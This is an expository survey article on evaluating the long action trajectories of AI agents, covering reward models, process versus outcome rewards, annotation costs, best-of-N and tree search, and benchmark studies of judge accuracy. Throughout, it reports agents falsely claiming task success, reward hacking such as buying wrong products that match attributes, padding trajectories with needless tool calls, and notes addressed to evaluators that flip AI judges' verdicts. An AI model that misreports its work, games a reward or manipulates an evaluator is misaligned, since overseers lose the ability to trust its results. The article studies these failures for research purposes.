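# Scoring the Long Action Sequences of AI Agents, and Separating Plan Generation from Plan Evaluation

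## Trajectories, plans and reward models

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps and receives the result of each action before it produces the next. Agents shop on websites, write and test software, and design experiments. Training an agent, or steering it while it works, requires judging how good its whole sequence of actions is. This is hard for long tasks because human labellers cost money and there are far too many possible sequences to try out. Much of the research therefore uses one component to produce actions or plans and another to score them. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards.

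### An agent shops for shoes

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated online shop built from 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent can only type a search query or click a button on the page. In a sensible attempt, it searches, looks through the results, opens one or more product pages, chooses a colour and clicks "Buy", which ends the attempt.

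After each action, the shop returns a page, which is the agent's observation. This page shows only part of the shop's state. For example, every product has a list of attributes, such as "waterproof" or "soft sole", that the scoring program uses but the agent never receives.

Researchers usually write such a task down as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. In the notation of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, it consists of a set of instructions $\mathcal{X}$, a set of environment states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$, and a transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ that fixes which state follows each action. The agent starts with an instruction $x$ and a first observation $o_0$. It takes an action $a_1$, the environment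 moves to a new state and returns $o_1$, and so on until the agent has taken $N$ actions. The record of the attempt is the trajectory,

$$h = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_N, o_N),$$

which an evaluator reads together with $x$.

The policy, or generator, is the model that produces the actions. Formally it is a probability distribution over the next action given everything so far. The probability of a whole run of actions is then a product, which Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write out in much this form:

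$$\pi(h \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \pi(a_n \mid x, o_0, a_1, \dots, o_{n-1}).$$

The shop is deterministic, so the same clicks always lead to the same pages. Two attempts at the same instruction differ only because the policy samples its actions at random. A poor first search query changes the context on which every later action's probability depends.

The horizon of a task is the number of steps between its start and its end. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats it as a property of the task, not of whoever attempts it. Buying the sneakers takes at least four actions (search, open a product, pick the colour, buy), even if an agent takes many more. Extra steps are normal. The human experts whom Yao and colleagues recorded visited an average of 11.3 pages per attempt, with a range of 4 to 114. The survey distinguishes the horizon from an agent's "time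 horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent can complete at a fixed reliability, such as 50 percent.

A plan is a proposed course of action, written before it is carried out. A plan for buying the sneakers might be to search for waterproof sneakers, skip anything over 90 dollars, check the sole in the description, choose black and blue, and buy. Unlike a trajectory, a plan doesn't contain the shop's replies, so whoever judges it has to guess what they would be.

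An evaluator is whatever assigns a score to a trajectory, a step or a plan. It may be a person, a program, a trained model, or a general-purpose model with a prompt that asks for a verdict. WebShop uses a program, which computes at the end of each attempt

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes wanted} + \text{options wanted} + 1}.$$

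The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, which makes four points. Waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with hard soles, at 80 dollars, earn three of the four, or 0.75. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score when the product is the wrong kind, because an agent could otherwise score fairly well by buying a wrong product that shares the requested attributes. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which can both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO".

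That would be a case of reward hacking, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define as getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. (The type factor does not close every gap. The program takes its attributes from the text of the listing, so a leaky shoe with a listing that promises otherwise gets full marks.)

### Learning a score from pairs

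WebShop can have such a program because human annotators wrote each instruction for a known target product. Tasks on the open web or in a research project have no known correct answer to check against, so engineers train a reward model, an evaluator that learns from examples. Each example is usually a pair of trajectories for the same instruction $x$, labeled as the better one, $h^+$ (the agent bought the black-and-blue sneakers), and the worse one, $h^-$ (it bought a red pair).

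The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, $R(x, h)$. To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects two such numbers to a preference. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training method from it. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers $h^+$ to $h^-$ at

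$$P(h^+ \succ h^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,h^+)}}{e^{R(x,h^+)} + e^{R(x,h^-)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,h^+) - R(x,h^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,h^+) - R(x,h^-)\big).$$

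Suppose the reward model gives the black-and-blue purchase 1.2 and the red one 0.3. The difference is 0.9, and $\sigma(0.9) = 1/(1 + 0.407) \approx 0.71$. So the model predicts a 71 percent chance that a judge would prefer the correct shoes, and the loss is $-\ln 0.71 \approx 0.34$. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would be 29 percent and the loss 1.24. If they were equal, the predicted chance would be 50 percent and the loss 0.69.

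Each training step pushes the score of $h^+$ up and that of $h^-$ down, in proportion to one minus the predicted preference (here 0.29). Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore hardly change it, and it learns mostly from pairs that it orders wrongly or scores almost equally.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.3 would give the same prediction and loss as 1.2 and 0.3. And since both members of a pair answer the same instruction, the loss would not change if all scores for sneakers went up by ten and all scores for sofas went down by five. A score of 1.2 therefore means only that the attempt ranks above the one with 0.3, and both may have failed to buy the right shoes. The scores are enough for choosing among attempts, but someone would have to calibrate them against known successes before using them to decide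 whether the task is done.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions that the Bradley–Terry model also makes about the people who judge: their preferences are transitive, a single number captures how much they value each option, the probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and the identity of the annotator makes no difference. Real judgements often break these assumptions. One shopper would give up the puffy soles to save 20 dollars and another would not, and a reward model that learns from both has to reduce their disagreement to one number.

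Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that the Bradley-Terry formula is optional because a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and ordinary yes/no classifiers can do this too. Pairs are still the common choice, and Chen and colleagues got better results with them than with yes/no labels in *ARMAP*.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

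An outcome reward, such as the one WebShop's formula produces, is a single score for a whole trajectory, given at its end. A process reward scores each step separately, for example the search query, the product that the agent opened and the colour it chose. Studies define a step differently. In WebShop it is a single search or click, while in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) it is a complete model response, which may contain reasoning, a tool call or a final answer. According to the same paper, process rewards are useful because trajectories with equal outcome rewards can differ in whether the evidence supports their intermediate steps. An agent that reads the description and confirms that the sneakers are waterproof gets an outcome reward of 1, but so does one that buys the first black-and-blue pair on the list and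 happens to be right.

Engineers can train a model to predict either kind. An outcome reward model learns from single trajectories with a label of success or failure, and it returns a probability of success. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, that number has a meaning without a rival to compare it with. (The literature is loose here. Lambert notes that some authors reserve the name for models that make a prediction at every token, while others apply it to any model that predicts whether an answer is correct.)

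A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. In mathematical reasoning, these labels are typically "correct", "neutral" and "incorrect". They fit an agent's actions less well, because clicking on the wrong product is hardly an error if the agent goes back with its next click. Xi and colleagues therefore score a step by how likely success is after it, and by how much the step changed that likelihood.

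### Three uses of a score

One use is to train the policy. The agent makes many attempts, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy. Lambert reduces the family of algorithms to one rule. In the notation of the shoe example, each action $a_n$ shifts the parameters by

$$\alpha \, w_n \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid x, o_0, a_1, \dots, o_{n-1}),$$

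where $\alpha$ is a small step size, the gradient term is the direction that makes action $a_n$ more likely, and $w_n$ is a number for how good the action was. A positive $w_n$ makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. In the simplest methods with an outcome reward, every action in a trajectory gets the same $w_n$, so a pointless detour on the way to the right shoes gets as much credit as the query that found them.

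Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The agent makes $N$ complete attempts at the same instruction, and the attempt that the evaluator scores highest, $\arg\max_i R(x, h_i)$, becomes the answer. The method is simple, but the policy uses $N$ times as much computation, and the environment must permit $N$ attempts. An agent can complete ten purchases in a simulated shop, but with a real credit card it would have to stop each attempt just before the purchase.

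Tree search scores attempts before they are finished. It needs only a way to generate new states and a way to evaluate them (*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, 2025). In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Koh, McAleer and colleagues ran tree search on working copies of popular websites. As the evaluator, they prompted a model to estimate the chance of success, from 0 to 1, given the instruction and the pages seen so far.

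The algorithm keeps a list of pages it has reached but not explored. It takes the most promising one, scores it, gets up to five candidate actions from the agent, executes each of them and adds the resulting pages to the list. When a branch scores poorly, the search returns to an earlier page and tries a different action. It stops when a score passes a threshold or when it has examined 20 pages, and then goes to the best page found. In 2024 the search raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 18.9 to 26.4 percent on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks.

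The three uses are compatible. Xi and colleagues use a single process reward model for all of them, with beam search as the tree search. At each step, the agent proposes several actions from each remaining state, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring few.

### Two separations

This literature uses similar names for two divisions of labour. One separates planning from execution. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a planner model to write the high-level steps and an executor model to turn each step into clicks. Both models are generators, and neither scores the other's work. The other division, which is the subject here, separates generating a plan or trajectory from evaluating it. A system can have either division without the other. For example, a separate evaluator can score a single model that both plans and clicks, while a system with a planner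 and an executor may have no evaluator.

Splitting off the evaluator makes sense if judging a sequence of actions is easier than producing a good one, and if the sequences that score well also work. Neither is obvious. Researchers who accept the split still disagree about what the evaluator should score, and when. Five positions stand out:

- Score the finished trajectory, as in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), where a second agent judges whether the task is complete and can inspect the environment itself to find out.
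- Score each step, as Xi and colleagues do, so that a bad search query costs the agent something even if the right shoes turn up in the end.
- Train a separate evaluator and let it choose among the trajectories of a policy that nobody retrains, which is the approach of Chen and colleagues in *ARMAP*.
- Grade the written plan before anyone carries it out, as Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, do for research plans with a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a grader checks one by one.
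- Reward each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be and ignore how things later turn out, which Farquhar and colleagues propose as a way to remove the incentive for reward hacks that take several steps to set up.

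## The cost of labelling and searching long trajectories

All five proposals are meant to reduce the need for human judgements of trajectories and for attempts at the task. Both took little time when researchers began to train deep-learning agents on human comparisons, because people compared clips of only a second or two.

### Clips of a second or two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the score. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to reward every action. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips and picked the better one in each pair. A reward model learned from their choices, and the agents trained on its scores.

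Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. For one game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues chose the length of their clips by experiment. The reward model learned much less from each comparison of single frames than from each comparison of clips. With very short clips, people needed a while to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per judgement grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. They therefore used roughly the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held. Earlier experimenters had asked people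 to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

To score individual steps from comparisons of clips, the method gives each step a score $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, adds up the scores within each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. This works when a short clip shows how well the agent is doing, such as whether a robot is running or lying on its back. A one-second clip of the shopping agent clicking "Buy" shows very little, because whether the click is right depends on the instruction and on pages that the agent read earlier. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent that learned from human comparisons never beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

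Anyone who trains an agent this way also has to pay for new labels as the policy changes. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The early clips contained no play of that kind, so the reward model had learned only part of the true reward.

### Reading a whole trajectory

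Judging one trajectory of a language-model agent can take a person about half an hour. The annotators of *TRAIL* (2025), a set of agent records with marked errors, took 30 to 40 minutes per record and earned $12.66 for each. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people spent a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, looking for the decisive mistake in 184 logs of agents that had worked together and failed. If an agent searched the web and found no answer, the annotator also has to visit the same sites to find out whether the answer was missing or the agent overlooked it.

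People are slow to review long trajectories even when models have already flagged the suspected errors. In *Counsel* (2026), people who only reviewed judge models' flags still took about 20 minutes per trajectory on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 30 on DA-Code, a set of data-analysis tasks.

Consider what this would do to the method of 2017. At half an hour per trajectory, 5,500 comparisons of whole trajectories, with every pair new, make 11,000 trajectories and 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. At TRAIL's rate the bill is about $139,000, where the labels for an Atari game cost $36. (The estimate is on the high side. A trajectory can appear in several pairs, and picking the better of two probably takes less time than marking every error.)

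Annotators also need to know the subject. Christiano and colleagues could hire contractors and describe each task to them in one or two sentences, but TRAIL's annotators all had expertise in computer science. For *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, the researchers did the labelling themselves, with the reference solution and access to the environment for doubtful cases. Written plans also need experts, and Goel and colleagues' human study of research plans took 225 hours.

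Some researchers design tasks so that the labels are known in advance and nobody has to read the trajectories to look for mistakes. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test for judges of computer-use agents, professional annotators designed pairs of slightly different tasks and recorded themselves completing both. A correct recording of one task is then a failed attempt at the other. The 850 trajectories still took 3,400 hours, or four hours each, which appears to include the time spent designing and recording the tasks.

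In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) build escape-room games from small problems with known answers, so a program can label every step of every run for free. They wanted free labels because each new model makes new mistakes, so its trajectories must be labelled afresh. But their approach requires the right answer to each step in advance, and nobody has those answers for an open-ended task on the web or in a laboratory.

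### One bit per trajectory

An annotator may spend half an hour reading a trajectory and then record only whether it succeeded or failed. That label carries at most one bit of information, and less if one outcome is much more likely than the other. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the label carries 0.47 bits on average. Identifying which step was faulty in a 156-step trajectory could provide up to $\log_2 156 \approx 7.3$ bits.

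An outcome reward treats every action in a trajectory alike, so it doesn't show which steps training should encourage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes useful steps in a failed attempt look the same as mistakes. Successful attempts can also contain mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' escape rooms, 8 to 30 percent of faulty actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved.

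*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a broken data pipeline, and gave partial credit for subtasks. Of the 782 runs, 6.4 percent passed, 62.8 percent made some progress without passing, and 30.8 percent got almost nowhere. A pass/fail grade would have recorded both of the last two groups simply as failures.

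Annotators have to read the record anyway, so they could also mark the faulty step, but they often disagree about which step it is. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired, in failed trajectories averaging 156 steps. At step 73 of one trajectory, an agent planning a trip mistook a price per night for the price of a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but not the lodging price. The median trajectory continued for another 48 steps after the decisive error. When two students labelled the same trajectory, they chose the same step in 40.3 percent of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 percent.

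Other studies report better agreement, usually measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the critical step in *CodeTracer* and ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels in *Failure as a Process* (2026), another study of coding agents. The students' 40.3 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4, because two people would rarely pick the same step out of 156 by chance.

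The difference may lie in how much help the annotators had. CodeTracer's annotators had the reference solution. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps, too many to label by hand alone, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and people corrected them. Two annotators who start from the same draft will probably agree more than two who start from nothing. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study also had help from a model, but it only summarised what the agents had done and did not suggest a cause.

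People seem to agree more about the harm an agent caused than about how the agent failed. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe trajectories. Each matched the final labels on the harm in 80 to 88 percent of cases, and on how the agent had failed in 60 to 72 percent. If this holds more widely, the labels that people get right most often are also the least informative about individual steps.

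### What a run costs

Trajectories are no longer cheap to generate. The average run in Li and colleagues' tests took 239 episodes (rounds in which the model issues commands and receives the output) and 88.9 minutes, used 9.8 million tokens, and cost $10.8, which is close to what TRAIL's annotators earned for reading one record. Because so few runs passed, the cost per successful trajectory was about $170, and about $39 for the best model, Grok 4.5.

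These runs had a time limit of 90 minutes, and most unsuccessful runs were still going when it expired. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to three hours, added tasks and tested newer models. The average cost rose to $48.4 per run. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 37 out of 77, at $397 per run. For every model, between 83 and 99 percent of the cost went to tasks that it never solved.

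Long runs cost so much because the model receives the whole history again at each step. If every step adds $k$ tokens, a run of $N$ steps reads

$$k + 2k + \dots + Nk = \frac{kN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens, so a run of twice the length requires about four times the reading. In the three-hour tests, the first hour accounted for 18 percent of the spending, the second for 31 percent and the third for 51 percent. These estimates use list prices and leave out the discounts that providers may give for repeated text, so real bills would rise less steeply.

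### The arithmetic of search

If people can label only a few trajectories, a program might try many more and keep the best, but it cannot try them all. Ten options at each of 20 steps make $10^{20}$ trajectories, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try every one.

Nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible agent would attempt. A more useful number is the chance that one of the agent's own attempts succeeds. If each step goes right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, then an attempt of $N$ steps succeeds with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.95$ and $N = 50$, this is 7.7 percent. The chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is

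$$1 - (1 - p^N)^m,$$

which passes 90 percent at $m = 29$. If each step were 99 percent reliable, three attempts would do. At 95 percent and 100 steps, it would take 388.

Real agents differ from this model in two ways, with opposite effects. First, they notice and correct some of their mistakes. If they didn't, an agent with 95 percent reliability per round would have about one chance in 200,000 of getting through 239 rounds. Second, attempts by the same policy resemble one another, so an agent that misreads the instruction once may well misread it 29 times.

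At $10.8 per run, 29 attempts cost $313, and then somebody has to identify a successful one. On average, 2.2 of the 29 attempts succeed and 26.8 fail. An evaluator that accepted every success and one failure in ten would accept 2.7 of those failures, so more than half of the runs it accepted would be failures. The agents can't be relied on to identify the successes themselves, because in the three-hour tests 92 percent of their claims to have finished came from runs that never passed.

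Tree search can catch a mistake at the step where it happens. If the agent had a perfect evaluator of single steps and could undo each step, it would need $1/0.95$ tries per step on average. The whole task would then take about 53 actions, compared with 1,450 for 29 complete attempts. In practice, evaluators are far from perfect and many steps are hard to undo.

### Undoing a step

Some actions, such as placing an order in a shop, are difficult to undo. Koh and colleagues, who ran their tree search on copies of websites, call these actions destructive. For real websites, they suggest a classifier that stops the search from trying such actions, or hand-written rules that block certain pages. Best-of-N is harder to make safe because it scores attempts only after they are complete.

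Harmless steps also take work to undo. The browser's back button may lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed into a form, so Koh and colleagues' program resets the website and repeats every action up to the page from which it will continue. Returning to a page 40 steps into a task would take a reset and 40 actions each time. Their search avoids some of the resets by giving each new page the score of the page before it, and scoring the new page itself only when the search reaches it.

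Repeating the actions works only if the website responds the same way every time, as Koh and colleagues' did. On a live site, another customer may have bought the last pair of shoes in the meantime. Koh and colleagues expect search to be easier in programming and spreadsheets, where a program can undo or reset the agent's changes.

An agent could also search in a simulation. Koh and colleagues propose, but do not test, using a world model, which predicts how the environment would respond to an action. The agent could then try out purchases and deletions without making them. But the evaluator would be scoring predicted pages, and prediction errors accumulate as action errors do. If each predicted page has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 77 percent after five steps and 36 percent after 20.

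### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much tree search depends on its evaluator. The generator was CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, and its tasks were to turn questions into database queries and to solve school maths problems with short programs. The researchers started with an evaluator that had access to the right answers, then controlled its accuracy by replacing the true score $s$ with $1 - s$ at a fixed probability.

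Best-of-N, called re-ranking in the paper, improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the evaluator's accuracy was set to 80 percent or lower. At 90 percent, its results rose sharply and it began to overtake the other methods. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

The language models of the time mostly fell short of this. GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct database query above the wrong one in about 76 percent of pairs, though it reached 94 percent in maths. Chen and colleagues looked at 50 pairs that CodeLlama had misjudged and found that in half of them, it had given the higher score to a query that did not run. They then checked whether each query ran and showed the evaluator what the query returned. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67 to 90 percent on one set of queries and from 64 to 89 percent on the other.

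Tree search still did not significantly outperform best-of-N. With the best evaluator on the first set, tree search answered 67.5 percent of the queries correctly and best-of-N answered 70.3 percent. This was partly because the evaluator sometimes gave a wrong beginning a high score, and the search then explored little else.

Koh and colleagues found that search helped agents on websites even when the evaluator was flawed. They tested several evaluators on a subset of 200 tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. LLaVA, in the third row, is an open model that was given only the current page.

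| Evaluator guiding the search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, average of 20 verdicts | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The true outcome | 43.5% |

Asking the same model 20 times and averaging its verdicts added 8.5 points, about twice the search's gain with a single verdict. Even using the true outcome as the score left more than half the tasks unsolved. The search looked at most five actions ahead and the agent stopped after five, while the hard tasks take a person ten or more. An evaluator also can't pick an action the agent never proposes.

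The same evaluator could instead choose the best of several complete attempts, a method called best-of-N. This levelled off at about seven attempts, with 30 percent of the tasks solved. A tree search that examined up to five pages at each step used about as much computation as five attempts and solved 32 percent. The two-point difference is four of the 200 tasks, which could easily be chance. Tree search was clearly ahead, at 37 percent, when it examined up to 20 pages, by which point best-of-N had stopped improving.

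The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Koh and colleagues' evaluator saw the page that each action led to, which is the same kind of evidence that helped Chen and colleagues' evaluators so much. The 90 percent threshold comes from short queries and programs written by a model that is now far behind current ones, and it may well differ for current agents.

### One long run or several short ones

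Extra computation can also let a single attempt run for longer. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recent models, using agents that try to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. During a run, an agent can submit its code, receive a test score, revise the code and resubmit it. On six tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each made one run of 12 or 24 hours. The paper compared this long run with the best of two or four independent shorter runs by the same model, which together used the same number of GPU-hours.

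On tasks about a single computation, the best of four short runs reached 102.6 percent of the long run's score. On tasks about a component with several parts it reached 96.9 percent, and on complete systems only 77.3 percent. The long run scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. The other three were all comparisons of Claude's runs. The percentages are rough because there were only two tasks of each kind, but the gap on complete systems is large.

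A likely reason for this gap is that each short run has to start from scratch, while a long one builds on everything it has already tested. A poor evaluator can't explain the gap, because the test scores measured performance directly and the best short run always counted. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, with six models and 25 tasks, 135 of the 150 runs still improved in the second half of their time, although the median gain was only about 3 percent. In 51 runs, a new best score came after at least a quarter of the run's time had passed without one. An evaluator that had stopped these runs for lack of progress would have lost those gains.

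The comparison might look different if spending on the model were held equal instead of GPU-hours. In Li and colleagues' three-hour tests, the first hour accounted for 18 percent of the cost but 58 percent of the solved tasks. At list prices, one three-hour run therefore costs about as much as five fresh one-hour runs. Whether the five would solve more tasks depends on how often a fresh attempt succeeds where the first one failed, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

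## The case for scoring the finished trajectory

An evaluator that waits until the agent has stopped can use the complete record to check whether the agent did the task, whether it also did things nobody asked for, and whether its final answer agrees with what the tools returned. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. The booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent then reported that it had "successfully booked" the flight, so anyone who reads only that report will think the run succeeded.

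In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much the rest of the record matters. The test inserted single faults into correct runs from a simulated support desk, so the right label was known for all 400 trajectories. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, received only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs. It flagged the clean runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical to those in the faulty runs. When the same judge received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all of these faulty runs and none of the clean ones.

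Waiting until the end also makes it easier to distinguish mistakes the agent corrects from those that cause harm. A shopping agent that adds an unwanted warranty to the cart may still remove it, and the harm is done only when the agent pays for it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that nobody can list all such side effects before the run, so their evaluator checks for them in a separate pass over the finished trajectory.

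### Who or what does the scoring

The simplest evaluators of finished trajectories are checks written in code, such as WebShop's formula and the τ-bench check that compares the final state of a customer database with the correct state. These checks take little compute and always give the same result the same score, but somebody has to write one for each task.

Prompted models and trained scalar reward models don't need such code, because they read the instruction and the record. Some evaluators are themselves agents, and can open the order page or list the files on the computer to check whether a claim is true.

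### What experts found in 1,302 web trajectories

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, compared the judgments of coded checks and prompted models with those of human experts. They ran four models as agents on 351 web tasks from five sets and collected 1,302 trajectories. Six experts reviewed the trajectories and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, or repeated actions in a loop. On a subset that a second annotator also labelled, the two annotators agreed about success in 89.3 percent of cases.

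Lù and colleagues mainly report precision, the share of accepted trajectories that really succeeded. An agent trained on the accepted trajectories will learn from many failures if precision is low. Of the 12 model judges, GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8 percent. Its recall, the share of real successes it accepted, was 83.1 percent.

The coded checks had higher precision, at 83.8 percent, but their recall was only 55.9 percent, so they missed almost half of the successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave this answer in a full sentence.

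Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common kinds of website, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3 percent of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3 percent. The coded checks gave success rates of 25.6 and 29.5 percent, and the GPT-4o judge gave 50.0 and 52.6 percent, so both wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

The model judges often accepted the agent's own account of its work. A user asked one agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and announced that it had found it, but did not buy it. The judge still wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. The judges were also very poor at finding side effects, although the record contained the evidence. Lù and colleagues tried four versions of a GPT-4o mini judge, and more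 than 92 percent of each version's side-effect warnings were false.

Some judges from late 2026 are still easy to mislead. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which are cheap judges that return a probability without writing any text. The tests mostly used single answers instead of trajectories. When the wrong answer included a note addressed to the evaluator, nine of these models reversed between 17 and 49 percent of their correct verdicts, while GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 reversed at most 2.3 percent. On long inputs, even the best decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points, so their low price may not justify using them to judge long trajectories.

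### Choosing the better of two trajectories

For many purposes, an evaluator only has to pick the better of two attempts. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test this ability with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories from agents that use software tools. Of these pairs, 484 are about complex planning, 361 about recovering from tool errors, 275 about requests for which the tools are irrelevant or missing, and 51 about refusing harmful requests. The evaluator reads the tool descriptions, the conversation and both trajectories. Random guessing would be right half the time.

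The flawed trajectory in a pair comes from one of three sources. Most are natural failures, which Wang and colleagues collected by running several models on the same task. Others contain a fault that a program inserted, such as a dropped budget limit or a failed call that the agent repeats unchanged. For the rest, a model edited the agent's text in a very good trajectory, for example so that it followed a constraint the user had since changed, but left the tool calls and their outputs alone. Wang and colleagues also controlled for length and formatting so that an evaluator could not just pick the longer or tidier trajectory.

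The table shows the accuracy of five evaluators. The average covers seven categories, four of them for planning.

| Evaluator | Type | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | prompted model | 69.96% | 68.77% | 55.88% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar reward model | 69.21% | 65.03% | 58.53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | prompted model | 69.07% | 47.53% | 78.43% |
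| GPT-5 | prompted model | 68.54% | 45.82% | 84.80% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar reward model | 66.96% | 66.23% | 54.90% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of all the evaluators. GPT-5 was the best at safety refusals, but on hard multi-turn planning it scored 45.82 percent, which is no better than guessing. With only 73 such pairs, that score is not reliably below 50 percent either. GPT-5 wrote the edited trajectories, and models tend to favour their own text, which may partly explain its low planning score. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash generated none of the trajectories and did almost as badly.

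Wang and colleagues identify several recurring mistakes:

- When a user changes a request midway, weak judges often reward the agent for carrying out the original plan.
- Judges give credit for needless tool calls and mark down agents that answer directly. An agent could exploit this by padding its trajectory with irrelevant calls.
- After a tool error, judges tend to reward any retry, even an exact repeat of the call that has just failed.
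- In safety cases, judges prefer "I lack the tools" to a refusal on principle, and they often overlook a violation at the end of a long and otherwise helpful conversation.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for prompted models, which read both trajectories at once. This result is probably based on few cases, because the average trajectory has fewer than 7,000 tokens in every category and the longest has 29,622, including the tool descriptions. An input can therefore exceed 32,000 tokens only if it combines two long trajectories.

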